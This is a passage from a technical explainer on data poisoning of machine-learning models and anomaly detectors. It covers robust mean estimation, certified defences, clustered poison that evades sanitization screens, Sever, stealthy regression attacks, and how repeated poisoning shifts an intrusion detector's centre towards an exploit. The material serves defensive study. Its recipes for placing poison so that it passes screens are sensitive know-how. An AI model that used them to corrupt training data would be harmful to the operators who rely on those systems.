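| Assumption about honest data | Order of the error | Error at ε = 5% | Data points for 10,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails no heavier than normal, covariance known | ε·√log(1/ε) | 0.087σ | 4 million |
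| Average fourth power bounded, covariance known | ε^(3/4) | 0.11σ | 0.9 million |
| Only an upper limit on the variance in every direction | √ε | 0.22σ | 0.2 million |

The last row needs the least data because it promises the least accuracy.

Finally, the poisoned share can't be too large. The proofs for the filter cover only ε below some small constant. The estimator in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean* works for any share up to about 28%, without being given the share in advance. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) goes almost to 50%, with a running time slightly worse than polynomial for general data with light tails. An operator who doesn't know the share also has trouble saying how far off the estimate might be. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) studies regions that should contain the true centre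 when the share is unknown, and finds that the difficulty of computing them is tied to how much is lost by not knowing the share.

### Can a fast algorithm do better?

The filter's error of ε·√log(1/ε) is somewhat larger than the unavoidable error, which is proportional to ε, because variance is a crude test. An attacker who can replace 5% of the data can delete the honest points that lie lowest along one direction, which raises the mean by 0.10σ and lowers the variance. Placing the replacements 2.1σ above the centre then restores the lost variance and raises the mean by another 0.10σ. The variance along that direction is no higher than before the attack, so the filter detects nothing, but the mean is off by 0.21σ. The median along that direction would be off by only 0.126σ, but the operator would have to know which direction to check.

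The operator could examine third and fourth powers as well as squares, but this takes much more computation. With 10,000 measurements there are some 10¹⁶ fourth-order products to average. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) proves that statistical query algorithms, which work from approximate averages, cannot avoid something like this much computation. Its proof uses data that are exactly normal in every direction except a hidden one, where they still match a normal distribution in their average, their average square and a number of higher powers. Almost every random direction looks normal, and the hidden one could be any of exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. To improve on an error of ε·√log(1/ε) by more than a constant factor, such an algorithm needs a running time of d raised to a power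 that keeps growing as ε shrinks.

This lower bound applies to an attacker who can delete honest data as well as add poison. Against an attacker who can only add points, an efficient algorithm with error proportional to ε has existed since 2017. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, it filters the data as long as many directions have slightly too much variance. Once only a few such directions remain, it searches those exhaustively and uses the ordinary mean in all the others. So with enough normal data of known covariance, extra measurements increase the error this weaker attacker can cause by at most a constant factor.

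The prospects are worse when the operator doesn't know the covariance. Suppose the honest data have a bounded average fourth power in every direction. An algorithm with exponential running time can then reach an error of order ε^(3/4), but the known general-purpose fast algorithms get only √ε, because finding the direction with the largest average fourth power is much harder than finding the one with the largest variance. *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (Hopkins and Li, 2019) shows that extending the current approach to higher powers would also give a fast algorithm for small-set expansion, the problem of deciding whether a large network contains a small group of nodes with few links to the rest. Many computer scientists conjecture that this problem has no fast solution. The result applies only to the current approach, so a different one might still succeed.

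Efficient algorithms have since improved for data whose tails are no heavier than normal in any direction. Their best guarantee for such data in general had been an error of √ε, although exponential-time algorithms could reach nearly ε. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) proves that these distributions always have short, checkable certificates that their higher powers are small in every direction. Efficient algorithms can use these certificates to reach an error of order ε^(1−1/p) for any fixed p, which gets close to ε as p grows.

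*Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (2026) proves a similar barrier for fitting a line to data with corrupted outcomes. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) finds another, using a hard case close to what a poisoner would want. Most of the data come from a normal distribution whose centre is shifted in a random direction, and a small second group hides the shift. The efficient algorithms that the paper considers can't distinguish this mixture from clean data centred on zero.

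### What the filter leaves in

Two kinds of poisoned points pass the filter. Some lie in scattered directions, and the filter can safely keep them because they hardly move the mean. The others lie on the same side of the centre but close enough to it that they add little variance.

An attacker who knows this can use the best poison for one measurement along the diagonal, with ordinary random noise in all other directions. At ε = 5%, the poison points lie on average 1.3σ along the diagonal, or 0.013σ in each measurement. They have normal lengths and normal distances from one another. The variance along the diagonal is about 1.054, and the mean moves by 0.066σ.

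With 10,000 measurements, an operator would need more than three million data points to distinguish a 5% excess in variance from the largest variance that chance produces. Even an operator who found the direction would still face the one-measurement problem, in which two honest centres 0.132σ apart fit the data equally well.

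## Does removing suspicious training points solve the problem?

The 3σ screening rule and the filter for means both throw out suspicious points before they compute a centre. An operator can do the same for any program that learns from data by scoring each training point, dropping the points with the worst scores, and training on the rest. Security researchers call this data sanitization. The scoring step is an anomaly detector, and poisoned inliers can get past it too.

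Most of the experiments concern classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes such as spam and ordinary mail. The attacker in these experiments wants to raise the test error, the share of new inputs the classifier gets wrong, no matter which ones. The error rates below don't apply to an attacker with a narrower aim, such as getting a detector to accept one particular intrusion, but the same kind of poison survives a screen in both cases.

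### A limit on what any surviving poison can do

An operator can test a screen against known attacks, but a better attack may exist. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) derived a limit on the damage any attack can do to a model protected by a given screen. They assume the attacker knows the honest data and the defender's whole procedure, and can add points but not alter existing ones.

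The screen uses the centre of each class, meaning the average of its points. The sphere rule removes a point that is too far from the centre of its own class in any direction, and the slab rule removes one that is too far from that centre along the line joining the two centres. A support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes with a flat boundary, then trains on the remaining points by minimising the total loss. A point's loss is 0 well inside the correct side of the boundary, rises to 1 at the boundary, and exceeds 1 on the wrong side, so the average loss is never smaller than the share of misclassified points.

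The limit follows from what training does. The trained model has the smallest total loss on all the data that passed the screen, so its total can't exceed that of any other model θ. Losses are never negative, so the honest points' part of the total can't exceed the total either. Per honest point, this gives

average loss on honest data ≤ L(θ) + r·M(θ),

where L(θ) is the average loss of θ on honest data, M(θ) is its largest loss on any point that the screen would accept, and r is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of honest ones. Suppose some model has L = 0.02 and M = 0.2, and the attacker adds 30% as many points as there are honest ones. The average loss on honest data is then at most 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08. The trained classifier gets at most 8% of the honest points wrong, wherever the attacker puts the poison.

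Any θ gives a valid limit, and the search for the lowest limit alternates between finding the accepted point that the current model handles worst and adjusting the model to that point. The points found along the way form an attack, and its damage approaches the limit as more points are added. On image data, the damage nearly matched the limit.

The limit relies on the approximations that the honest training data resembles the data the classifier will meet later, and that the screen removes too few honest points to harm the model. Computing it also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offered it as a way to compare defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a running system.

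### When the poison helps to build the screen

The researchers first gave the defender the true centres of the classes, which no real defender has. They tested this clean-data screen on MNIST-1-7, a set of 13,007 images of handwritten 1s and 7s, and on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. The attacker added three points for every ten honest ones, which makes ε about 23%. No attack they tried raised the test error above 4% on either data set, compared with computed limits of 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish.

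They then had the defender estimate the centres from the training set as it stood, poison included.

| Data set | Added poison, relative to honest data | Centres computed from | Test error without poison | Test error with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 30% | clean data | 1% | 4% at most |
| MNIST-1-7 | 30% | poisoned data | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | 30% | clean data | 1% | 4% at most |
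| Dogfish | 30% | poisoned data | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB film reviews | 3% | clean data | 12% | 23% |

Guessing between two classes gives an error of 50%, so the poisoned MNIST classifier did little better than guessing. The screen was of the same type in both cases, and only the data used to compute its centres had changed.

Removing suspicious points can fail partly because the poison shifts the cutoff used to detect it. Suppose the honest data have mean 0 and known standard deviation σ, and the operator removes points more than 3σ from the mean of the poisoned data. If 23% of the data sit at a single value x, the mean moves to 0.23x and the upper cutoff to 0.23x + 3σ. Poison at about 3.9σ then passes and moves the screened mean by about 0.9σ. If the rule were centred on the honest data, the attacker could move the mean by only 0.69σ.

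That gain is modest, and the larger one in the MNIST attack came from the slab rule. The rule measures distance along the line between the class centres, so poison that moves a centre also turns the line. The attacker placed almost all the poison at one spot that was far outside the region the clean-data screen would have accepted, but inside the turned slab.

The effect was much weaker with no more than 5% added poison, and the researchers could still certify that both image data sets were safe, even with poisoned centres. A screen built from contaminated data can therefore still help, but the attacker's influence over it grows with ε, adding to the damage done by the poisoned points that pass the screen. An operator who screens each new batch with a detector trained on earlier batches faces this problem again at every retraining.

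The film reviews show that clean centres aren't enough either. The classifier predicts from a review's words whether it is favourable. Adding 750 fake reviews to the 25,000 in the IMDB training set almost doubled the error, even though the screen used the true centres. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the 89,527 different words in the data, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable. Each extra word gives the attacker more room inside the sphere without moving the two classes further apart. By contrast, the MNIST-1-7 classes are so well separated that any point that passes the screen is nearly harmless.

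The true worst case for the reviews may be higher than 23%. A fake review must contain whole words, which made the best attack hard to compute, and the upper limit for text was far above what the attack achieved.

### Why crowded poison looks normal

Many screens will remove a strange e-mail that has nothing similar near it. A hundred strange e-mails that resemble one another are harder to detect, because they change what the screen treats as usual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) built attacks on this observation in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. They placed poisoned points close together and chose the positions so that the points would do as much damage as possible while still passing the screens. The poison could influence all five of the common screens they tested.

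| Screen | Points it removes | Why a tight cluster can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Points far from the centre of their class | The cluster pulls the centre towards itself |
| Slab | Points far from their class's centre along the line between the classes | The cluster shifts and turns the line |
| Loss | Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Fitting many similar points lowers the total loss, so the model fits them |
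| Singular-value decomposition | Points far from the few directions in which the data vary most | The cluster's own direction becomes one of those few |
| Nearest neighbours | Points far from the points closest to them | Poisoned points are one another's neighbours |

The attacks added 3 poisoned points for every 100 honest ones. On the Enron data, about 4,000 e-mails sorted into spam and ordinary mail, roughly 124 fake messages raised the test error from 3% to 24%. On the film reviews, the error rose from 12% to 29%. The screens stopped earlier attacks that weren't designed to evade them, so an operator who had tested only with those attacks would have thought the screens adequate.

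The filter for means does the opposite of the singular-value screen. It removes points far out along the direction of largest variance, so it can remove a cluster of poison that passes the screen.

Removing exact duplicates would not help much, since poisoned points only have to be near one another. Legitimate data also form clusters, and a rule that flags tightly clustered points would flag newsletters or automatic log messages at least as readily as poisoned points.

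The new attacks again barely affected MNIST-1-7, which suggests that the distribution of the clean data matters at least as much as the choice of filter. Data from a network monitor that records thousands of traffic measurements, few of them relevant to a given intrusion, is probably more like the film reviews than the digits.

Researchers have also questioned how well published attacks work in practice. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark from the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning, compared many poisoning methods under the same conditions. It found that the methods' success depended heavily on details of the test set-up, and concluded that they may not work in realistic settings. This is a good reason to be cautious about any single error rate, but it is less reassuring for an operator whose attacker can keep adjusting the poison to the system in use.

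### Scoring points by their pull on the model

A poisoned point's appearance doesn't reliably show whether it does harm, so Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, scored points by their effect on the trained model. Each training point's gradient describes which change to the model's parameters would reduce the loss on that point fastest, and how fast. Sever trains the model on all the data, runs one pass of the filter for means on the gradients, and retrains on the points that remain. It repeats this until the gradients vary little enough in every direction.

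This works because training ends where the gradients cancel. Suppose poison makes up a share ε of the data, and at the trained model the honest points still pull in some direction with average strength g. The poison must pull the other way with the same total force. There are fewer poisoned points, so each must pull harder, by a factor of (1 − ε)/ε on average. At ε = 5% that is 19 times as hard. The two opposing pulls contribute

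(1 − ε)·g² + ε·((1 − ε)·g/ε)² = g²·(1 − ε)/ε

to the variance of the gradients, which is 19g² at ε = 5%. If the honest gradients have a standard deviation of s, and the operator keeps removing points until the total variance falls to about s², then g can be at most about s·√(ε/(1 − ε)). For 5% poison this is 0.23s.

Sever's published guarantee has the same form. The honest data's remaining pull on the final model is of order s·√ε, regardless of the number of measurements, even if an attacker replaces honest points. When the loss is bowl-shaped, as for the support vector machine, a small remaining pull means that the average loss on honest data is close to the lowest possible. The guarantee means less for a neural network, whose loss has many flat places, including some where the loss is high. In every case, the guarantee covers only the average over honest data and doesn't limit the loss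 on a single input that an attacker chooses.

The theorem also requires enough data, and honest gradients with limited variance in every direction. For support vector machines, the required sample is of order d/ε, where d is the number of features. The Enron data have 5,116 word features, so 1% poison would require about half a million e-mails, but the training set had 4,137. The extra loss that the theorem allows for support vector machines is of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at ε = 1% before constants, far too much to explain good results on spam.

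The evidence for Sever on spam is therefore experimental. With 1% poison, its test error was at most 7.3% across all the attacks tried, against 3% on clean data. The worst errors of the simpler screens ranged from 13.4% to 20.5%. The attacks used the method of Koh and colleagues, which was strong for the time. On a drug-discovery task with 10% poison, Sever had an average squared error of 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data and between 1.51 and 2.33 for the alternatives. Most of the alternatives did worse than no screening because they removed mainly clean points, which raised the poison's share of the remaining data.

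Sever did less well in the 3% test on Enron. It kept the error at or below 7% for 42 of 48 attacks, but the error reached 13.5% in the worst case. The model classified some of the poison correctly in the first round of training, so those points had a gradient of zero and Sever couldn't find them. Removing the rest changed the model, which then misclassified the hidden points, but by then the two planned rounds were over. A third round brought the error down to 7.4% or less for the remaining six attacks. Diakonikolas and colleagues added this round after seeing which attacks had succeeded. They also used the true share of poison to decide how many points to remove, and an operator would have to guess that share.

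The Sever paper reports that the method performs best when no direction dominates the honest gradients, but real data often have a few directions with very large variation. This weakness matters for network traffic, where the daily cycle of busy and quiet hours caused the same difficulty for the filter for means.

### Stealthy poison against newer defences

By 2026, research had turned to attackers who plan for detection from the start. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) studied regression models, which predict a number such as the interest rate on a loan. An operator who notices poison may throw away the whole training set, leaving the attacker with nothing. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues therefore expect a sensible attacker to do less damage per point to lower the chance of discovery, and to make up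 for it with more points. Adding points may take almost no extra effort in a network of identical sensors that share one security flaw.

The attacker knows the training data, the type of model and how the operator trains it, but not which defence the operator uses. The attack maximises a weighted combination of damage and stealth. At a weight of α = 1 only damage counts, and at α = 0.1 stealth dominates. Stealth is measured by comparing the poison with the model that clean data would give. The risk is lowest for poison whose values differ from that model's predictions, in either direction, by one standard deviation of the ordinary prediction errors. Poison exactly on the predictions would be even harder to notice, but it would not move the model. For an estimate of a centre, the worst poison is also densest at about one standard deviation from the middle.

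They tested linear models on loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use, with poison shares from 0 to 45%, and small neural networks on the first two. Their measure of a defence was the percentage by which it reduced the test error compared with using no defence, so a negative figure means that the defence did harm. The main defences were:

- TRIM, which repeatedly keeps the subset of points that the model fits best and retrains on it;
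- regression with Huber's compromise between the mean and the median;
- Sever.

Without any defence, the stealthier attacks did less damage, as expected. But at α = 0.1, most defences made the model worse than leaving the poison in. Even at α = 1, some defences helped only when the poison share was low, for example below 15%, and otherwise made the model worse. Huber's method did poorly on every data set except household energy. The results for neural networks were worse overall.

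The TRIM defence can do harm because it relies on poisoned points having larger errors than honest ones. With enough poison close to the honest data, the model shifts towards the poison and the honest points end up with the larger errors. In one constructed example, TRIM removed several honest points and none of the poisoned ones. In another, with more extreme poison, it began to fail when the poisoned share reached about 24%, even though the researchers had given it the correct number of points to remove.

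Part of the harm comes from the test conditions. Defences that need a removal rate in advance were set to remove 40% of the data, because the tests included up to 45% poison. When a training set contains only a little poison, and that poison does little damage, removing 40% of the data lowers accuracy whatever the attacker does. An operator who expected 5% poison would remove far less data and lose less accuracy. Sever's theory also doesn't guarantee good results when 20% or more of the data is poisoned, and TRIM and Sever usually did help at low shares. The tests therefore don't undermine the earlier case for Sever when ε is small, but they are evidence against relying on it when an attacker may control a quarter of the sensors.

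Carnerero-Cano and colleagues proposed a defence, BayesClean, that needs no estimate of the share of poisoned points. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives a prediction for each point and a standard deviation that measures the prediction's uncertainty. Poison that is inconsistent with the clean data increases this standard deviation, so the band of acceptable values widens as the amount of poison grows. BayesClean keeps points within half a standard deviation of the prediction, flags those between half and one and a half, and rejects those farther away. In the experiments, it also discarded the flagged points.

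BayesClean roughly matched the other defences at low shares of poison and beat most of them once the share passed 20% to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. However, it can discard many honest points. If honest errors are normally distributed and there is no poison, a band of half a standard deviation on each side contains only 38% of the honest points. The attacker also didn't know about BayesClean, and earlier screens had looked adequate until someone designed poison to pass them.

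DUTI, one of the stronger competitors, uses a small set of trusted clean points to find the training points responsible for errors. It did well on most of the data sets but poorly on house prices, where it had only eight trusted points.

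## When does a small shift grow over repeated retraining?

When a detector retrains on new data, an attacker can add more poison every round. Once the threshold has moved, the next round's poison can sit slightly farther out. Whether these shifts add up depends on how the detector replaces old data and how much honest data it keeps learning from.

### Where each poison point should go

The first analysis of this problem came out of work on virus and intrusion detection. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) credits it to a 2005 thesis by Blaine Nelson and a 2006 workshop paper by Nelson and Anthony Joseph. The detector, which Barreno and colleagues also analysed, accepts a point as normal if it lies within a fixed radius r of the mean of the training data. It adds only the points it accepts to that data, a practice known as self-screening.

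In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) extended the theory to detectors that forget old data and to attackers who supply only part of the traffic. They assume the attacker knows the detector's current state and can add points but not change existing ones. Assuming the attacker knows the state is realistic for a network monitor, since someone who can watch the same traffic can train nearly the same model.

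Suppose the training data consist of N points with mean c. Adding a point x moves the mean by

(x − c)/(N + 1).

The detector discards any x farther than r from c, so adding x moves the mean by at most r/(N + 1). To move it that far toward the intrusion they want the detector to accept later, the attacker places x at distance r from c, on the straight line from c to the intrusion. The accepted region moves with the mean, so the attacker can place the next poison point at distance r from the new mean, in the same direction.

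Kloft and Laskov measure the attacker's progress by the displacement D, the distance the centre has moved towards the target divided by the radius r. The detector accepts anything within one radius of its centre, so if the intrusion lies four radii from the original centre, the attacker needs D = 3. The radius stays fixed throughout. Kloft and Laskov point out that operators usually set it by hand after looking at false alarms, and that if the detector learned its own radius, the attacker could poison that too, as with the estimated spread in the single-round attack.

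### Forgetting makes the attack cheap

Start with n honest points and suppose that everything after that is poison. If the detector never forgets, the first poison point moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) radii, the second by 1/(n + 2), and so on, because each new point is averaged with a longer record. After i poison points the displacement is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

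Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n·(e^D − 1) points, or about 19,000 when n = 1,000 and D = 3. This number grows exponentially with D. If the operator halves the radius, D rises from 3 to 7 for the same intrusion, and the attacker needs about 1.1 million points. However, a tighter radius also flags more honest data.

A detector that never forgets can't follow ordinary changes in traffic, though, and following them is the reason for retraining. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a training window of fixed size n, in which each new point replaces something old. In the version that is easiest to analyse, the new point replaces one point's worth of the current average:

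new centre = c + (x − c)/n.

Each poison point now moves the centre by r/n, regardless of how many came before it, so after i points the displacement in units of r is D = i/n. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by 3r takes 3,000 poison points.

Most operators would drop the oldest point. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as similar to the averaging rule, and under both the number of poison points the attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to D. But dropping the oldest point is worse for the operator than averaging. Early in the attack, the dropped points are honest ones near the original centre, so each replacement moves the mean by more than r/n. Later, the window contains only poison, spread evenly along the centre's path. The newest point is then one radius ahead of the centre and the oldest one radius behind, so the centre moves two radii for every n points.

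| Displacement D | Poison points needed, nothing forgotten | New point replaces part of the average | New point replaces the oldest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 405 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 693 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 1,670 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 2,670 |

The table assumes n = 1,000. For small displacements, the columns hardly differ, so a long memory protects the operator only from attackers whose target is far outside the accepted region.

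Replacing the stored point closest to the new one keeps the window varied, but the centre's displacement still grew linearly when Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule. They added 500 poison points to a window of 100, placing each one where it would move the centre most. In few dimensions the rule did about as well as never forgetting, but in many dimensions it did worse than the averaging rule. Stored points are farther apart in high dimensions, so the attacker can put the new point farther from the one it replaces.

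### Retraining in batches

Barreno and colleagues showed that when a detector retrains once a week instead of after every point, an attacker who wants to move the centre the same distance in fewer weeks needs more poison points. Within one round, every poison point has to lie inside the current region, so even a huge batch moves the centre by less than one radius. Points from early rounds also stay in the training data and make the centre harder to move later.

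Their argument, applied to a detector that starts with n honest points and never forgets, gives a simple optimal plan. The attacker increases the size of the training set by the same factor in each round. To achieve a displacement D in T rounds, the total number of poison points must be at least

n·[(T/(T − D))^T − 1].

For n = 1,000 and D = 3, the attacker can't succeed in three rounds. The attacker needs 255,000 points over four rounds, about 34,000 over ten, and about 21,000 over 52. With more rounds, the number falls towards the 19,000 needed when the detector retrains after every point. Spreading the attack over more rounds therefore greatly reduces the traffic the attacker needs, and it also makes the change in any one week smaller.

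### Honest traffic pulls the centre back

The attacker normally supplies only part of the traffic. Suppose each new point is poison with probability ε and honest otherwise, and the honest points are centred on the detector's original centre. Kloft and Laskov first assume that the detector accepts all the honest points, no matter where its centre has moved.

With the averaging rule, a poison point moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. An honest point pulls it back by D/n on average, because honest points lie D radii behind it. The expected change per point is

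[ε − (1 − ε)·D]/n.

The push from the poison is the same at every step, but the pull grows as the centre moves away. The two balance at

D = ε/(1 − ε).

This ceiling is 0.053 radii at ε = 5%, 0.25 radii at ε = 20% and one radius at ε = 50%, and the attacker can't raise it by continuing for longer. It equals the number of poison points per honest point, so an attacker must send one poison point for every five honest ones to move the centre by 0.2 radii. At ε = 5%, the centre gets 61% of the way to the ceiling after n points and 94% after 3n.

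The same ceiling applies to the simple detector that refits its mean every week on a new batch of readings. In the first week, 5% poison at 3σ moves the centre to 0.15σ. In the second week the poison can sit at 3.15σ, but the extra 0.15σ has only 5% weight in the average, so the centre moves to 0.1575σ. The third week adds another 0.0004σ, and the centre approaches a limit of 0.158σ, or 0.053 of the 3σ radius. Almost all of the shift therefore happens in the first week.

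However, the attacker's share must stay limited at all times. The theorem assumes that poison and honest points arrive in random order. If an attacker can send 200 points in a row while honest users are quiet, a detector with a window of 1,000 moves by 0.2 radii before any honest point can pull it back. The attacker can then launch the intrusion immediately. An operator can't rely on a low share averaged over a month if the window covers only an hour.

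Chance also moves the centre around its average position. Kloft and Laskov prove an upper bound on this variation that shrinks as the window grows. For ε = 5% and a window of 1,000, the standard deviation of the displacement is at most 0.024 radii, nearly half the ceiling. With a window of 100,000, it is at most 0.0024 radii. The ceiling is therefore reliable for large windows, but with a small one the attacker may only have to wait until chance moves the centre far enough.

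The worst poison in this theory all lies on a single line from the centre towards the target. With 10,000 measurements it sits about 102σ out along that line, so the filter for means would find and remove it. But the attacker only has to pass the theorem's detector, which checks just the distance from the centre.

### When the detector starts to reject honest data

As a self-screening detector's centre moves towards the target, honest points on the far side fall outside the radius, and the detector stops learning from them. Kloft and Laskov note that the centre then moves faster, because fewer honest points pull it back.

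For a single normally distributed measurement and a detector radius of 3σ, poison can move the centre without limit once its share of the data, ε, exceeds about 32.5%. The honest data pull the centre back with a strength roughly equal to their distance from it times the share of them the detector still accepts. This pull peaks when the centre is about 2.1σ away, then falls because moving farther loses more pull from newly rejected honest readings than it gains from the rest. Above the threshold, the poison's push exceeds the maximum pull. At ε = 30% the centre stops at 1.53σ, while at 35% it keeps moving, and once the detector rejects practically all honest data, each round moves it by another 3σ.

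The tipping point is lower when each point has many measurements. With 10,000 independent measurements, honest points typically lie only about 2σ inside the detector's threshold of 102σ. Moving the centre by 20σ, a fifth of the radius, makes the detector reject about half of all honest data. By the same calculation, the tipping point is about 11%.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to limit the false-alarm rate. If the detector would reject more than a share α of honest points, the operator stops the updates and returns to an earlier, safe state. The cap restores a ceiling for every ε below 100%, and the argument needs only small changes. The detector still accepts at least a share 1 − α of the honest points, which weakens the pull towards the original centre by at most that factor. The honest points that it does accept may now lie slightly nearer the target on average, since the rejected ones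 come from the far side. Honest positions along the line to the target average zero, and none is farther than one radius from the centre, so leaving out a share α of them adds at most α to the sum of the others. The expected change per point is therefore at most

[ε + (1 − ε)·α − (1 − ε)(1 − α)·D]/n,

and the ceiling is

D ≤ (ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α)).

With ε = 5% and α = 0.5%, the ceiling is 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 if the detector accepts all honest points. The ceiling rises to 0.108 at α = 5% and 0.32 at α = 20%, so the cap must be strict to be useful. The theorem also assumes that honest data are symmetric along the attack direction, so that returning to the safe state gives the attacker no advantage.

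To apply the cap, the operator has to measure false alarms, which means knowing which flagged points were honest. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing incoming data for a period such as 24 hours and training on it only after estimating the false alarm rate. A cap that is too low would keep updates off almost permanently. An attacker might also trigger the cap by sending traffic that looks like false alarms, and a detector that can't update will soon be out of date. That would be an attack on availability, which the theorem doesn't cover.

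### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They drew 2,950 requests from about 145,000 as the honest data. The intrusions used 20 exploits from Metasploit, a collection of working attacks that security testers use. The detector represented each request by how often every possible three-byte sequence occurred in it, which gives nearly 17 million measurements. Only about 250 directions accounted for 99% of the variation between honest requests.

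An attacker can't send an arbitrary point in this space, because the point has to correspond to an actual request. Kloft and Laskov got close to a chosen point by joining pieces of honest requests together in suitable proportions. The attacker can put the resulting text in the body of a request type that doesn't need one, where the server will ignore it. However, this makes the requests long, and long requests attract attention.

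In the first test, the attacker controlled all the new traffic, and the detector replaced the stored request nearest to each new one. The attack succeeded for all 20 exploits, though it was about half as fast as the simple averaging formula predicts, partly because building real requests required approximations. The attacker needed to send about 5 to 88 requests, or 2% to 35% of the detector's 250-request window.

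These numbers are small because the exploits were just 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the accepted region. At these distances, a detector that kept all its past data would have been only slightly better. When n = 1,000, the formula for unlimited memory gives 196 points to reach the farthest exploit, compared with 179 for a fixed window. The exponential growth in the number of points needed, which made the 2006 result encouraging, matters only for much more distant targets.

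Kloft and Laskov used the ceiling on the shift to calculate how much of the traffic an attacker must control when the detector also receives honest traffic. An exploit D radii outside the boundary requires a share of at least D/(1 + D), which they call the critical share.

| Exploit | Distance beyond the boundary, in radii | Critical share of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 | 5.5% |
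| PHP include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| IIS Unicode attack | 0.153 | 13.3% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV exploit | 0.179 | 15.2% |

The critical share was between 13% and 15.2% for 15 of the 20 exploits and below 10% for the other five. Kloft and Laskov then simulated the attack on the two extreme cases. For the WebDAV exploit, which had a predicted critical share of 15.2%, the attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. For the WebAdmin exploit, which had a predicted critical share of 5.5%, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%.

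This is good evidence that the formula describes a real detector, since the honest requests were real traffic. It's weaker evidence about how safe such detectors are in general, because the traffic came from one institute before 2010 and the simulations mixed honest and poisoned requests at random. The critical shares also depend on how far each exploit lies from ordinary requests in this representation, and an attacker would need much less poisoned traffic for an exploit close to the boundary.

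Kloft and Laskov argue that generating 5% or more of a busy site's traffic would be very expensive. That is plausible for a site with a million honest requests a day, where the WebDAV attack would take about 179,000 extra requests daily. On a small company's server with 1,000 honest requests a day, the attack would take only about 179, which a single laptop can send in a few seconds.

### What changes when the centre is a median

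The theory above is about the mean. For a median, the one-round bound rules out growth if the operator refits on a completely new window each time. With 5% poison and steady normal data, the median of each window is at most 0.066σ from the honest centre, apart from chance variation. That bound depends only on the poisoned fraction ε and the honest distribution of the current window, not on last week's centre, so the same limit holds after a year of weekly attacks.

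The error can grow only if something carries it from one round to the next. This can happen when the operator keeps a running total, estimating each week how much the centre has changed and adding that to the old value. If the attacker can bias each estimated change by 0.066σ in the same direction, the centre is off by 3.4σ after 52 weeks. Carrying over old estimates doesn't always cause this problem. If the operator instead averages the last ten weekly medians, the result is still within 0.066σ of the true centre, because each median is.

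Self-screening is the other way to pass on an error. The old centre decides which of the new points the detector learns from, so a bad centre can produce a bad training set. Suppose that all the poison gets through and that the detector accepts a share a of honest data. The share of poison in the data that the detector learns from, the effective contamination, is then

ε/(ε + (1 − ε)·a).

| Share of honest data accepted, a | Effective contamination at ε = 5% |
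|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 34% |
| below about 0.053 | more than 50% |

In the last row, the median passes its breakdown point. The attacker still sends only 5% of the traffic, but the detector has thrown out so much honest data that most of what remains is poison. An overly strict screen can also raise the poison's share without any shift of the centre. If an operator retrains on only the most typical tenth of the honest traffic, and an attacker makes all the poison look typical, the training set is 34% poison.

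The formula understates the problem in one respect, because the honest data that survive screening are those nearest the displaced centre rather than a random sample. If the centre has moved to 3σ, the detector accepts readings between 0 and 6σ, which include half of the honest data. The median of that half is 0.67σ, or 0.76σ with the poison included.

Even so, the median recovers in this example, moving from 3σ to 0.76σ in one round and to 0.08σ in the next. The table below gives the centre's position after many rounds of self-screening, for a single normal measurement with a radius of 3σ and a known σ. The poison always sits at the edge of the accepted region.

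| ε | Mean, all honest data accepted | Mean, self-screening | Median, fresh window, no screening | Median, self-screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.158σ | 0.163σ | 0.066σ | 0.068σ |
| 20% | 0.75σ | 0.80σ | 0.32σ | 0.32σ |
| 30% | 1.29σ | 1.53σ | 0.57σ | 0.58σ |
| 40% | 2.0σ | no limit | 0.97σ | 1.02σ |

Self-screening adds very little to the median's error until ε reaches about 45%, when that error, like the mean's, no longer has an upper limit. At lower shares, the median's advantage over the mean is larger than in a single round, because the mean's errors are large enough to make the detector reject honest readings and the median's are not. A robust estimator therefore limits the error in each round and keeps honest data in the training set for the next.

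This protection assumes that the centre starts in the right place and that ε stays low. At ε = 5%, the median returns to the honest data if the centre starts no more than about 4.6σ away. Beyond that, the detector accepts less than 5.3% of honest readings, so most of the points it accepts are poison. The median is then a poisoned point, and the centre moves a full 3σ in every later round. An attacker with 5% of the data can't push the centre that far in small steps, but a single bad period could.

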